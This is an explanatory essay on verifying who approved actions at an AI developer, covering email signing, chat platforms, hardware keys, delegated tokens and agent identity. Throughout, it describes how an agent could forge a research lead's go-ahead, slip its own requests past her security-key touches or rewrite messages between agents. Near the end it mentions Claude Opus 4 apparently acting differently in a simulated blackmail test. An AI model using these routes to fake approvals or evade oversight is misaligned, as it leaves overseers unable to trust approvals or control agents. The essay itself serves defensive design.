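With S/MIME, an organisation called a certificate authority issues the lead a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to lead@lab.example. The engineer's mail program has a built-in list of authorities it trusts. It checks that one of them vouches for the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and ideally that the address on it matches the sender's. Certificates are easy to get, as Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Johnny, you are fired!*. For the most basic sort, a public authority usually checks only that the applicant can read mail at the address. An agent with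 access to the lead's mailbox might therefore be able to get a new certificate in her name.

OpenPGP has no central authority. The lead generates a key and attaches her name to it, but anyone else could make a key with her name on it, so the engineer has to confirm that this one is hers. He can do this himself, for instance by comparing a short code with her in person, or he can rely on people who have vouched for her key by signing it. Müller and colleagues report that this "web of trust" has proved hard to use, bad for privacy and difficult to scale.

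If a thief takes the lead's laptop, somebody has to cancel her key. An S/MIME authority adds the certificate to a published list of cancelled ones, and an OpenPGP user publishes a signed notice. These steps help only if the engineer's mail program checks for them. The thief could also set the laptop's clock back and sign a go-ahead that appears to come from the day before the theft, because the signing device normally supplies the time of signing. To expose this, an auditor would need an independent record of when the message first existed.

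A typical mail program shows only a seal or a tick near the sender's name. The reader has to click once or twice to see the details of the certificate or key.

The signature may also cover less than the reader assumes. *SoK* points out that OpenPGP leaves the From and Subject lines unprotected. If the lead names the run only in the subject line, someone could change that line and reuse her signed go-ahead for a different run. Both standards have extensions that protect header lines, but Müller and colleagues found that few mail programs supported them.

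### Two decades of failed usability tests

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP 5.0, a program whose interface was then considered good. Most of them failed. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015), Scott Ruoti and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer PGP tool, Mailvelope, and only one of ten pairs managed to exchange encrypted email.

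Few people have adopted the technology since. Müller and colleagues put Enigmail, then the main OpenPGP add-on for the mail program Thunderbird, at about 150,000 users on a working day. One exception they mention is Debian, a volunteer software project with more than 1,000 members, which relies on signed email when it votes on its leaders and proposals.

These tests probably make personal signing look harder than it would be at an AI developer. The participants were beginners who had to manage their own keys, and much of the difficulty came from encryption, which requires the sender to find the right public key for each recipient. The lead needs only her own key to sign, and the company could install it for her.

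### Valid seals on false messages

Müller and colleagues tested whether they could make an unsigned or wrongly signed email look properly signed in 25 widely used mail programs, of which 20 supported OpenPGP and 22 supported S/MIME. They counted an attack as a success if the fake was indistinguishable from a properly signed email when the reader opened it. Their attacks succeeded in 14 of the 20 OpenPGP programs and 15 of the 22 S/MIME programs. In ten of those 14 OpenPGP programs and seven of those 15 S/MIME programs, the reader could not have found the forgery even by clicking through every detail the program offered.

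None of the attacks broke the cryptography. Some put a picture of a seal inside the message, which worked in programs that displayed the real seal there too. Others hid an old, genuinely signed email inside a new one, so that the program verified the old text but displayed the new. In a third group, the attacker signed with his own valid key while the program showed somebody else's name. About half of the programs avoided this last problem by naming the signer next to the message, a practice Müller and colleagues consider safe.

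The programs date from 2017 and 2018, and the researchers reported the flaws to the programs' makers, so the counts don't describe today's software. But the conditions for the attacks are easier to meet inside a company. To hide an old email, an attacker needs one message that the victim has signed. Every colleague of the lead has some, and so does any agent that reads the team's mail. To sign under another name, an attacker needs the reader's program to trust their own key. An OpenPGP user on the open internet might never accept a stranger's key, but a company's mail programs would trust the keys of all its staff.

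The lead could also sign something without meaning to. *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could trick people into signing text of his choice by getting them to reply to a specially prepared email. The signature would be valid and would come from the lead's own key and device, but she would not have knowingly approved the words. The paper found 17 of 19 OpenPGP programs and 21 of 22 S/MIME programs vulnerable to at least one of its attacks, though these figures include attacks that decrypt mail.

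### Signing inside one company

DMARC's developers considered S/MIME as a third check but decided against it. Herr and Levine explain that S/MIME is meant to authenticate users to each other, not to authenticate domains, and that getting everyone's keys to everyone else is often "a showstopper" by itself.

This is much easier for a single company. It already knows who its staff are, so it can run its own certificate authority, issue each person a key on their first day and cancel it on their last. It manages their laptops, so it can make the mail program trust only that authority for internal mail, which would also block the certificate that an agent obtained through the lead's mailbox. It can also choose the mail program. In the 2019 tests, the S/MIME displays in Outlook and Apple Mail allowed only weak forgeries, in which some signs of a valid signature appeared but others were missing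 or contradictory.

Personal signatures can lose much of their value when companies manage the keys for convenience. Some companies keep everyone's private keys on a central server, which signs each outgoing message. Staff have nothing to install or lose, but the server signs whatever comes from the lead's mailbox, including anything an agent writes there. The engineer sees the lead's signature, but it is no better evidence than the lead's login. Keeping the key on the lead's laptop is safer, at least until an agent can operate the laptop too, and keeping it in separate hardware is safer still.

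Forwarding also causes problems for personal signatures. If the lead's manager forwards her signed go-ahead, S/MIME drops her signature by design, and the manager is supposed to sign the new message. The engineer then has proof that the manager's key signed an email quoting the lead, but no proof that the lead wrote the quoted text, which anyone could have typed. In an example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, a customer-service agent mistakes an invented approval quoted in an email for a real one and pays a $4,200 refund.

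In the 2019 tests, Müller and colleagues also fooled all five mobile apps they tried. The lead's phone needs its own access to her key, or any approval she sends from it will go out unsigned.

An unsigned approval might not stop the engineer, because a missing seal is easy to overlook. Web browsers have mostly solved a similar problem by warning people about insecure connections instead of marking secure ones with a symbol. Müller and colleagues call such warnings infeasible for email as long as most messages are unsigned. But a company could sign all its internal mail, including automatic notices from calendars and ticket systems, and then warn readers about anything unsigned.

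Personal signing would need to be thorough. If a fifth of the imaginary developer's 200,000 daily messages are emails and 1% of those lack a valid signature for some innocent reason, its staff will see at least 400 false warnings a day. That is about one per employee every two working weeks, which is probably often enough for people to start ignoring them.

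## Chat, tickets and code changes: what the platform vouches for

A chat message normally carries no signature, whereas an email carries one from the company's domain that the engineer's mail server can check. When the research lead posts in Slack or Microsoft Teams, her app sends the text to the platform's server over a logged-in connection. The server stores the text with her account ID and delivers both to the engineer's app, which displays her name and photograph. The engineer cannot verify any of this himself, so he relies on the platform to have recorded the right account.

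That is decent evidence that a stranger didn't write the message, because a stranger would first have to log in to someone's account. It is weaker evidence that the message didn't come from software that already has permission to post, or from someone who administers the platform.

### Whose name appears on a post

Slack treats anything a program does with an employee's user token as the employee's own action, while posts made with a bot token carry the app's name (Ussery, *Bot and user tokens explained*, 2026). Ussery recommends bot tokens for most purposes.

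Ussery also writes that a user token indicates that a user's actions triggered the message. That inference is reasonable for an app that posts when somebody clicks a button. But an agent may post during a task that the lead gave it hours earlier, and Slack lets connected AI programs schedule messages for later, so the go-ahead could appear under her name while she is asleep.

An app can also post under a person's name without holding their token. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, an app with an extra permission can choose the name and picture on a post, making it appear to come from someone in the conversation. Slack tells developers to do this only when that person has agreed. But the permission is granted to the app, so Slack relies on the developer to get consent.

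When a bot posts under a person's name and photo, Slack still records the message as a bot's, according to a Slack developer on GitHub. The sample record in Slack's documentation includes a bot's identifier. An agent that reads the channel through Slack's programming interface could check for that identifier and ignore approvals from bots, but an engineer reading the same channel is more likely to look at the photo.

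In Teams, Microsoft lets a program send live messages either as a signed-in user or as a bot added to the conversation. The sample record in Microsoft's *List messages in a chat* has fields for the sender's application, device and user account, but only the user account is filled in. If the record of the lead's go-ahead looked like that, an investigator could not tell from it whether she typed the message or an agent sent it through her account.

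Ticket systems have the same weakness, because a connected program may be able to fill in the "approved by" field. Some ticket systems also write to other platforms in an employee's name. ServiceNow's *Add permissions to the Microsoft Azure application* describes storing an access token for each user and opening a Teams chat with a first message on a support worker's behalf. The recipient is relying on ServiceNow as well as Microsoft.

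The same agent's work can appear under different names in different systems. If the lead lets Anthropic's Slack agent use her calendar or email for a task, Anthropic records the work under her name. But when the agent proposes a code change, Anthropic names the agent's GitHub app as the author, even if she requested the change in a private message.

### Edits, deletions and back-dated messages

By default, Slack members can edit their own messages at any time. A program can edit messages too, but Slack's *chat.update method* limits it to those from the account whose token it holds. An agent with the lead's token could therefore change a "not yet" that she had typed herself. Slack usually marks edited messages, but not when a program edits one using "blocks", Slack's system for laying out text and buttons.

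Since May 2026, Slack has let the managers of a workflow (an automated sequence of steps) edit and delete the messages the workflow sends. If the safety committee announces its approvals through a workflow, whoever manages that workflow can later reword or delete the announcements.

According to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, owners and administrators can permanently delete other members' messages in channels they belong to, but it does not list rewriting those messages among their powers. Slack also says that a program acting for a user can delete any message that user can, so an agent connected to an administrator's account could remove a colleague's safety warning.

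A company can easily limit editing and deletion. Slack's *Manage permissions for message editing and deletion* describes settings that let administrators forbid editing or allow it only for a set time after posting, and let owners reserve deletion for administrators. These settings apply to a whole workspace or organisation, and staff would probably resent being unable to fix typos anywhere in it. A large company could instead create a separate workspace for approvals and forbid editing there.

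Teams lets companies import old conversations from another platform. During a migration, an approved app can add messages to an existing chat or channel, naming any user in the company as the author and giving each message a past date. The date must be later than the conversation's creation date, but the app can first move that creation date back. In Microsoft's examples, the author appears in the record of an imported message in the same way as in the record of an ordinary one.

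Someone who controlled such an app could forge a go-ahead from the lead and date it last Tuesday. An agent with access only to her account could not, because the feature works only with an app's own credentials and an administrator has to consent to the permission. A company that has finished moving its old messages can remove the permission.

### What an encrypted connection protects

Encryption does not prevent any of this if it covers only the connections to the server. Chat platforms commonly use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web browsing. One TLS connection protects the message from the lead's laptop to the server, and another from the server to the engineer's laptop. Someone listening on the office wifi can neither read the message nor change it unnoticed. But the server handles the plain text in between, so an intruder on the server could change "not yet" to "go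 ahead", and the engineer's connection would still be secure.

Messages between agents have the same problem. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that communicate through outside services, which decrypt the traffic to pass it on. It simulated an attacker who rewrote messages on the way. In AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, the attack succeeded on every code-writing task when there was no defence. In another framework, CAMEL, the attack's success rate on multiple-choice questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%, depending on how the agents were connected.

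MIRROR defends against this by sending each message along several routes. With five routes, it works like this:

1. The sender's software fixes the exact form of the message and computes its hash.
2. Three of the routes carry the message and the hash. The other two carry only the hash.
3. The receiver's software counts how many of the five routes report the same hash.
4. If at least three agree, it accepts a copy of the message that matches that hash. Otherwise it rejects the message.

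An attacker on one route can change the message and recompute the hash, because the method uses no secret key, but the new hash won't match the hashes from the other routes. In the tests, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and every attack succeeded at three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works. As an alternative, they tested having another AI model judge each message. This used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) in one test and blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in another.

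The vote is useful only if the routes fail independently. A company can survive an attack on any single provider if it divides five routes among three providers as two, two and one, but not if all five go through the same provider. The routes in the experiments all shared one underlying system, so the tests didn't measure how independent real routes would be.

If the imaginary developer's chat, email and tickets all trust the same login system, they aren't independent routes for the lead's go-ahead, because an intruder in that system could control all three. MIRROR also assumes that the sender is honest. An agent misusing the lead's account could win the vote by sending the same false message by every route.

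Lun and colleagues accept that digital signatures would prevent tampering in transit. They avoid signatures because somebody would have to issue, store and replace each agent's private key, and because agents tend to leak information they have been given. The objection about managing keys is weaker inside one company, which already manages accounts for its staff and software.

### Four flaws in Microsoft Teams

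*Exploiting Microsoft Teams* (Charikov and Vanunu, 2025) reports four faults that the two researchers found, for the security company Check Point, in how Teams displayed names and edits. Outside guests and malicious employees could both exploit them without special privileges.

| What somebody could falsify | What the reader could no longer rely on | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A sent message, by changing it without the "Edited" label | The text being the original | 8 May 2024 |
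| The name displayed for a private chat | The identity of the other person | 31 July 2024 |
| The sender's name in a notification | The identity of the sender | 13 September 2024 |
| The caller's name in an audio or video call | The identity of the caller | October 2025 |

The first flaw affected the evidence that a message was unaltered, and the other three affected the evidence of where it came from. Charikov and Vanunu demonstrated the unmarked edit on their own messages, which shows that senders could revise what they had said without the change being marked, but not that they could rewrite a colleague's words. The notification flaw is closer to the case of the lead's go-ahead, since a nine-word message fits on a phone's lock screen and the engineer might act on it without opening the app.

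Charikov and Vanunu describe how attackers could have used the flaws but do not report any real attacks. Users got the fixes without doing anything, which is an advantage of having one company run the service. But the last fix, for the caller's name, came 19 months after the researchers told Microsoft about the problem in March 2024. An engineer might well rely on that name if he phoned to check a suspicious message and someone called him back. Charikov and Vanunu say Microsoft gave a public tracking number only to the notification flaw, although Check Point's shorter announcement applies the number to all four. A customer who followed lists of known vulnerabilities might therefore have heard only about the notification flaw.

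### Signing messages on the sender's device

Some chat systems sign each message on the sender's device. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group messaging that the IETF published in 2023, works this way. Each device in a group has its own private key, and a credential links the matching public key to a person. The lead's device signs her message and then encrypts it for the group. The server passes the message on but cannot read it. The engineer's device then decrypts it and checks the signature.

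The signature also covers the group's identity, so nobody could copy the lead's signed go-ahead into another group and have it pass verification there. She would still need to name the run in her message, because one group may discuss several runs.

The engineer's device has to identify which key belongs to the lead. MLS leaves this to a separate authentication service, which a company would probably run itself. Anyone who controlled that service could register a false key in the lead's name, so MLS shifts some of the engineer's trust from the chat server to the authentication service, which does much less and is easier to guard.

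Matrix, an open standard for chat between different servers, uses two kinds of signature. The sender's server signs messages, much as mail servers do with DKIM. In encrypted rooms, the sender's device also signs each message with a temporary key. It has already sent the public half of that key privately to the other members' devices, so members can check the signature themselves. An outside auditor would also need evidence that the temporary key came from the sender's device.

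Device signatures would make it possible to detect when the server had silently changed a message. They would fix false names only if the engineer's app displayed the name linked to the key and ignored any other name sent with the message. Some email programs failed to do this.

### Signal's deniable messages

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, deliberately makes it hard to prove to outsiders who sent a one-to-one message. The two devices use message authentication codes instead of signatures. The engineer could therefore be confident that a go-ahead came from the lead's device but couldn't prove it to an auditor.

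This suits private conversation. Someone who confides in a friend may not want the friend, or anyone who steals the friend's phone, to have mathematical proof of what they said. The protection is limited, because a manager or a court may still believe a screenshot.

A company usually wants an approval that the lead can't disown later. MLS signatures are better suited to this, though the standard guarantees neither deniability nor non-repudiation.

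Signing everything could harm staff, however. If an agent signed an incriminating post with the lead's key, she would find it harder to clear her name than if the post were unsigned. Employees might also hesitate to raise half-formed safety worries if every remark became permanent evidence. A company could reasonably require signatures on approvals, safety findings and emergency instructions but leave ordinary conversation unsigned.

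Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* suggests another way to separate the two. A sender could attach a cryptographic tag to an important email, text or chat message to declare that they are accountable for it. Recipients could use the tag to report an inappropriate message, which would lower the sender's reputation score. The score makes little sense among colleagues, whose employer already knows who they are. The declaration is more useful, because the lead would be taking responsibility for the message whether or not an AI model drafted it.

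### What a company would give up

Signal and MLS encrypt messages end to end, so only the participants' devices can read them. The chat server can't search old messages, keep a readable archive for lawyers or scan for leaked secrets, all of which the company may depend on. In MLS, new members can't decrypt messages sent before they joined, so an engineer who arrives in June can't look up a decision from March unless someone shares the old messages.

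Encrypting the company's chat would also stop an AI developer's internal agents from reading it by default, and they depend on that access. Somebody would have to add each agent to the conversation as a participant with its own key, which would have the benefit of making the agent sign under its own name. A company could add an archive in the same way, but each addition gives an intruder another place to read the messages.

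Many of these drawbacks come from the encryption rather than the signatures. A company could have the lead's device sign her messages and still let the server read them, as S/MIME already allows for email. Search and archives would keep working, and the engineer could detect a changed word. But he might not notice a missing message. If the lead signed a go-ahead on Monday and a withdrawal on Tuesday, a server that dropped the withdrawal would leave him with a go-ahead whose signature was still valid.

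### Signed commits, Sigstore and SLSA

Software developers do more to sign their work than office workers do to sign chat messages. Most of them record changes to code with Git, a program that stores each change as a "commit". Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, which include the author's name, the date and the hash of the commit before it. If somebody alters an old commit, its hash and the hashes of all later commits change, so anyone who has kept a later hash can detect the alteration.

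The author's name is free text, however. Git copies it from a setting on the programmer's computer, so an agent could enter the lead's name and email address there. GitHub, a website that hosts code, matches commits to accounts by that address, so it could display the commit with the lead's picture. The agent would still need an account with permission to upload code, and GitHub separately records which account uploaded the commit.

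The lead can provide better evidence by signing her commits with her own key. GitHub then labels them "Verified", and a company can set it to refuse unsigned commits to important code. But if a colleague uses GitHub's website to combine several of her commits into one, GitHub signs the new commit with its own key, so the reader must again rely on GitHub for evidence that the changes are hers.

Sigstore, an open-source project, spares developers from keeping a private key for years. In its usual form, it works like this:

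1. The lead's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. She logs in with an account she already has, such as her work account.
3. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that links her email address to the new public key for about ten minutes.
4. Her software signs the code, adds a record of the signature to a public log and discards the private key.
5. Anyone who checks the signature later also checks that it was made during those ten minutes.

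A thief who takes the lead's laptop a month later will find no key to steal, and turning back its clock won't help him because the time comes from outside the laptop. But Sigstore relies on the login, so an agent that can log in as the lead can get a certificate in her name. A developer that doesn't want its staff's activity in a public log can run its own copy of Sigstore.

Programmers' signatures cover the code they write, but computers run programs that another system has built from that code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for recording how programs are built. Its central record, called provenance, lists the system that built a program, the version of the code it used, and the program's hash. The first level requires only that this record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep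 its signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so that an agent that slips a command into them can't sign a false record.

These methods are practical partly because software does the checking. The system that installs programs can reject every one that lacks valid provenance, while an engineer may overlook a missing seal on a message. At an AI developer, the lead could give her go-ahead for the run by signing a commit that names its exact settings, and the launch system could block the run without that signed commit.

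### Valid signatures on harmful programs

A valid signature identifies the key that signed a piece of content but doesn't show that the content is safe. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025) describes two cases from Windows, where software companies sign their programs so that users can see who published them. The article's author oversaw that signing system at Microsoft around 2001.

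Attackers offered customers of River Financial two versions of a fake "River desktop app". One was ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-control program, set to connect victims' computers to the attackers' server. It had a valid signature from its publisher, ConnectWise, but the signature did not cover the setting that chose the server. The other was a similar program from Atera. Anyone with an email address could sign up for a free trial and receive an installer that Atera had customised for them and signed.

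The signatures correctly named ConnectWise and Atera and gave investigators somewhere to start, so the article's conclusion that the identity in such a signature "becomes meaningless" goes too far. But victims couldn't tell from the signatures who would control the program once they had installed it. Security staff couldn't easily block the publisher's certificate either, because that would also have blocked the software for companies that used it legitimately.

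An AI developer could make both mistakes. If it ran a service that signed any code its agents submitted, the signature would show only that the code had passed through the service. The article recommends that automated signing systems require approval for each request and keep a record of what they signed. The ScreenConnect problem could arise in a training run if a signed program read the location of its data from an unsigned settings file. Somebody could then edit the file to make the model train on different data, and the program's signature would still be valid.

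## Tying a signature to a person when agents act through the same accounts

A valid signature shows only which key was used to sign a message, and an agent that works on a research lead's laptop with her permissions may be able to sign messages with her key.

A company will probably have to make the lead's key harder for software to use, to protect her most important messages. It will probably also have to give agents their own identities, so that they don't need hers and it's clear who sent the other messages.

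### From a key in a file to a separate screen

The weakest arrangement is to keep the lead's signing key in a file on her laptop. A passphrase may protect the file, but a helper program often keeps the key unlocked for hours so that she doesn't have to retype the passphrase. During that time, an agent running under her user account could use the helper to sign messages. If the agent also got the passphrase, it could copy the key and keep signing from another computer until someone revoked the key.

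Software can't copy a key that never leaves a piece of hardware. A security chip in the laptop, or a small device plugged into it, generates the private key, takes in hashes and returns signatures. The agent can still request any number of signatures, but only while it has access to the laptop.

Some devices also wait for a touch before each signature. The agent then can't forge a message unless the lead touches the device, but she may do so without realizing what she is signing. She might touch the device 20 times a day to log in or sign code. If the agent submits its own request just as she expects to log in, she will probably touch the device, see that the login hasn't gone through, and touch it again. On some devices, one touch can cover every request in the next 15 seconds, which makes it easier to sign a batch of commits but also lets an agent get its own requests signed without another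 touch.

A fingerprint or PIN stops a thief, or a colleague at the lead's unlocked laptop, from signing as her. It protects much less against the agent, because the lead herself would supply the fingerprint or PIN, but for the wrong request.

The strongest arrangement is a separate device that shows the text on its own screen and signs exactly what it showed. An agent that controls the signer's laptop could display one message there and send another to the device, but the signer would see the second message before approving it. This works best when the text is short and the signer can understand it. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page on which its staff reviewed a transfer. The staff's hardware signing devices had screens, but they showed the transfer in a technical form that was hard to interpret,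 so the staff relied on the web page.

A phone app could do the same job cheaply, since staff already carry phones. But it would be a separate screen only while the agent couldn't also control the phone.

### What the WebAuthn flags record

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, already lets a company demand a touch, fingerprint or PIN. Its designers meant it for logging in to websites, but a company could adapt it to approvals like this:

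1. The approval server hashes the text that the lead is to approve, together with a random number, and sends the result to her browser as a "challenge".
2. The browser adds the address of the website that sent the challenge, hashes the two together and passes the hash to her security key.
3. The security key waits for her touch, and checks her fingerprint or PIN if the server asked for that.
4. It writes a short record containing two yes-or-no flags. "User present" means that somebody interacted with the device, usually by touching it. "User verified" means that the device also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN.
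5. It signs the record and the hash together. The server then checks the signature, the challenge, the address and the flags.

The server can require both flags, and an agent on the laptop can't change them without invalidating the signature. But neither flag records what the lead saw. The security key receives only a hash, so it couldn't display the message even if it had a screen. If the agent altered the page in her browser, she might approve a training run while thinking she was logging in to the payroll system, and both flags would still be accurate.

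An early version of WebAuthn had an optional feature for showing text on the security key itself, but browsers didn't adopt it and the next version dropped it. In a related standard for online payments, the browser shows the payee and the amount, and the signature covers both. That protects a customer from a dishonest shop, but not from an agent that controls the browser.

The device sets the "verified" flag when the PIN is correct, without checking who typed it, so a colleague who knows the lead's PIN can set the flag too. Many passkeys also sync across a person's devices. Another flag shows whether a key can sync, so a company could refuse such keys for approvals.

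With Anthropic's Slack agent, Claude Tag, the lead can approve a prompt without approving the text that the agent then posts. When a task in a channel needs her own calendar or email, the agent shows a prompt that only she can see. If she chooses "Allow", it uses her accounts and posts most results without asking again. If she chooses "Allow with review", it shows her each result before posting. If she saves either choice for future tasks, the prompt stops appearing. Under "Allow", the agent still holds back results that a check flags as sensitive, but Anthropic designed that check to catch confidential material, such as passwords and medical details, not statements that she might disagree with. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require review of every result.

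### Typed by a person, or read and adopted by one

No device, even one with a separate screen, can prevent the lead from signing an AI model's draft without reading it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, raises the possibility that people will passively click through approvals, creating "the illusion of oversight".

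A company could require people to type important messages themselves, but this would be hard to check. A keyboard that certified its keystrokes would also certify a model's draft that the lead had retyped word for word. The rule would prevent people from using dictation, translation or standard wording. The engineer needs to know that someone with authority over the run has considered the review and accepts responsibility for going ahead, whoever chose the nine words. A safety control for approvals should therefore require that a person has read and adopted the text, regardless of who typed it.

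Safety findings are a partial exception. Suppose three evaluators each sign a statement that a new model passed its tests, and the same AI model drafted all three statements. Each evaluator may have read and adopted the text, but the company has something closer to one opinion than three. The opinions would be more independent if each evaluator recorded a judgment before seeing any draft. Requiring evaluators to type their own statements wouldn't help, since they could ask the model for an assessment and type that.

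A company can't prove that the lead read a text, but it can make it more likely that she did. The signing device could record how long the text was on the screen. At about 240 words a minute, an 800-word statement takes more than three minutes to read, so if she touches the device to sign after four seconds, she hasn't read it all. Waiting four minutes is only weak evidence that she has, because she may have been doing something else. Asking her to type the name of the run would be a better test, as long as she couldn't copy and paste it from the screen. She will probably read the statements if she signs two a week, but probably not if she signs 50 a day.

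### Tokens that name the person and the agent

Most of an agent's messages don't need a person's signature if they appear under the agent's own name. OAuth, the standard behind many delegated credentials, has an extension from 2020 for tokens that name both a person and the software acting for them. A token for an agent that posts the lead's progress notes might contain:

- Subject: the research lead
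- Actor: notes agent 12
- Permitted action: post in the project channel
- Expiry: ten minutes from now

A chat system that received this token could label the post "notes agent 12, for the research lead". An ordinary user token would identify only the lead. If the agent hands part of the task to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent as the actor and list the first one inside that entry. Under the standard, systems must decide what to allow based only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as background information. An auditor could trace the whole chain, but a system that followed the standard wouldn't refuse a request because an untrustworthy agent had handled it earlier.

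The token shows that somebody delegated a type of action to the agent. The delegation happened before the agent wrote the message, so it isn't evidence that the lead approved the wording. The token also helps only if the agent has no other access to her account. An agent that can use the chat session open in her browser can post as her without the token.

Standards bodies are still working out how companies should use such tokens. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outline a proposed NIST project on how access systems can tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and log its actions under its own identity. Their February draft consists mostly of questions, including how to bind an agent's action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The draft received over 600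 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

The Frontier Model Forum also lists identity among its open problems. It points out that the designers of OAuth and similar systems assumed predictable software and a single authenticated party. A token that names both a subject and an actor accounts for the additional party, but it doesn't make the agent predictable. The notes agent is allowed to post in the project channel, so it can post "The review is done, you can start the run" there as easily as a progress note.

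### Claude Tag: an agent with its own accounts

When Anthropic's Claude Tag works in a Slack channel, other systems record its actions under service accounts, which an administrator sets up for software to use. The agent works in an isolated environment that stores no credentials. When it requests data from a warehouse, for example, the request goes through a proxy that checks the administrator's rules and attaches the credential. The agent can therefore use the credential but can't copy it, as with a hardware key.

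Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains why the agent doesn't use a user's identity in channels. Several people may direct it at once, so no one person's permissions are right for the task, and it may keep working long after the person who asked has logged off. In private messages, it uses the individual's own accounts, though now not for code changes. According to an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, those changes also carried the user's name.

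The drawback is that the agent's access in a channel "never changes based on who asked". Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls one result "authorization laundering", where a product manager who isn't allowed to reverse a software release could get the agent to do it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the article. Borah works at Akto, which sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to stress the gaps.

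Anthropic agrees about the facts here, though. In its own article, it explains that someone who can't open a code repository can ask the agent to read it, if the channel's settings allow, and defends this as unusual but necessary for agents that serve a whole team. In the same article, it advises administrators to set each channel's access with its least-privileged member in mind. It also warns, in documentation that Tenable quotes, that access attached to a public channel extends to anyone who joins. Anthropic switches the agent off by default in channels that include outside guests.

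Knowing who made a request matters more when the request is an approval than when it is to read a file. When Claude Tag calls certain connected systems, it presents a signed token that is valid for ten minutes. According to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, the token identifies the customer's organisation and the agent, and sometimes the Slack channel, but carries "no claims about the person behind the request". If the imaginary developer's launch system accepted this token as an approval, it could not distinguish an intern's request in the channel from the lead's. The system would need separate evidence that the lead had approved the run.

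Borah also complains that connected systems log the agent's name rather than the requester's, and that the instruction behind an action may be a buried Slack message or a comment in a document. Anthropic's documentation states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked", which contradicts Borah's caveat that Anthropic's own log ties each task to a requester. Investigators can trace code changes back to the Slack thread they came from, and some Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of the agent's sessions. But a thread identifies the requester only by account, so investigators would again be relying on Slack.

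Anthropic plans to add a check on the requesting user's own permissions, and a way for a user to approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. Borah advises customers to configure the product as if neither existed until Anthropic ships them, which is sensible. The permission check would address the product manager's case. The single-action approval is closer to what the lead needs, provided it shows her the exact action and not just a request for access.

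### Checks that run before an agent acts

The agent waiting for the lead's go-ahead also has to decide whether a message approving the work really came from the lead. Claude Tag partly addresses this problem for tasks that use someone's personal accounts. Other people's requests in the thread can't use those accounts, and Anthropic designed the agent to treat their messages as information, not instructions. Treating messages this way depends on the model's judgment, which a well-written forgery might defeat. The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that no text the agent reads can override them.

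For a training run, the control could be part of the tool that launches jobs:

1. The agent asks the tool to start the run and gives it the reference number of the lead's approval, not the text.
2. The tool fetches the signed approval itself and verifies the signature.
3. It looks up whether the signer may approve a run of this size.
4. It checks that the approval names this run and these settings, hasn't expired, and hasn't already launched another run.
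5. It starts the run or refuses.

Even if a forged chat message then deceived the agent, the run wouldn't start. A company could protect other actions in the same way, such as changing an agent's standing instructions. But doing this for every casual request would make the agents tiresome to use.

Messages between agents raise a further difficulty. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) notes that Google's protocol for connecting agents authenticates the communication channel but doesn't show who built the other agent or what model it runs. This is less of a problem when one organisation controls every agent, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls "singular governance". The imaginary developer can look up its own agents in a register, but it still can't tell from an agent's identity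 where that agent got its instructions.

Origin labels could supply that information. Software outside the model attaches to each piece of text a list, *L*, of where it came from. When an agent combines several inputs, its output gets all of their labels:

*L*(output) = *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ …

If an agent summarises the lead's message together with a web page, the summary carries the labels of both sources, and so does anything a second agent writes from it. The launch tool can then reject an approval unless the lead's verified message is its only source.

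In rough outline, CaMeL, one of the designs the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads any untrusted text. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each action. Text on a web page can't add steps to the program, but it can still put false information into existing steps.

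Text keeps every label it picks up, so after a few exchanges between agents, nearly everything may be labeled "web", and staff will be tempted to override the warnings. Labels also record where text came from, not whether its meaning has changed. If an agent summarized the lead's "not yet ready" as "ready", the summary's labels would still be correct. For approvals, it is safer to pass along the original signed message than anyone's summary of it.

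### Whether signatures would give tests away

One objection to signing is that it could spoil tests in simulated companies. If a model could verify every real message from a person, an unsigned message would suggest a simulation. The model might then behave differently, as Claude Opus 4 seems to have done in the blackmail experiment.

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes special tags that a model is meant to recognise, so that AI companies can make sincere offers to their models and be believed. Only designated staff could place the tags around a statement. The company would filter the tags out of other inputs and, with narrow exceptions, promise never to put a lie between them. Forethought describes the policy as a rough draft and acknowledges that the more clues a model has that an offer is genuine, the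 harder it becomes to run experiments that depend on fiction.

A safety control can avoid that tension because the model never needs to see the signature. The chat server can remove signatures before the agent reads the text, while the launch tool verifies them separately. In a simulation, a dummy launch tool can give the same replies as the real one, so the model sees the same kind of text in both settings.

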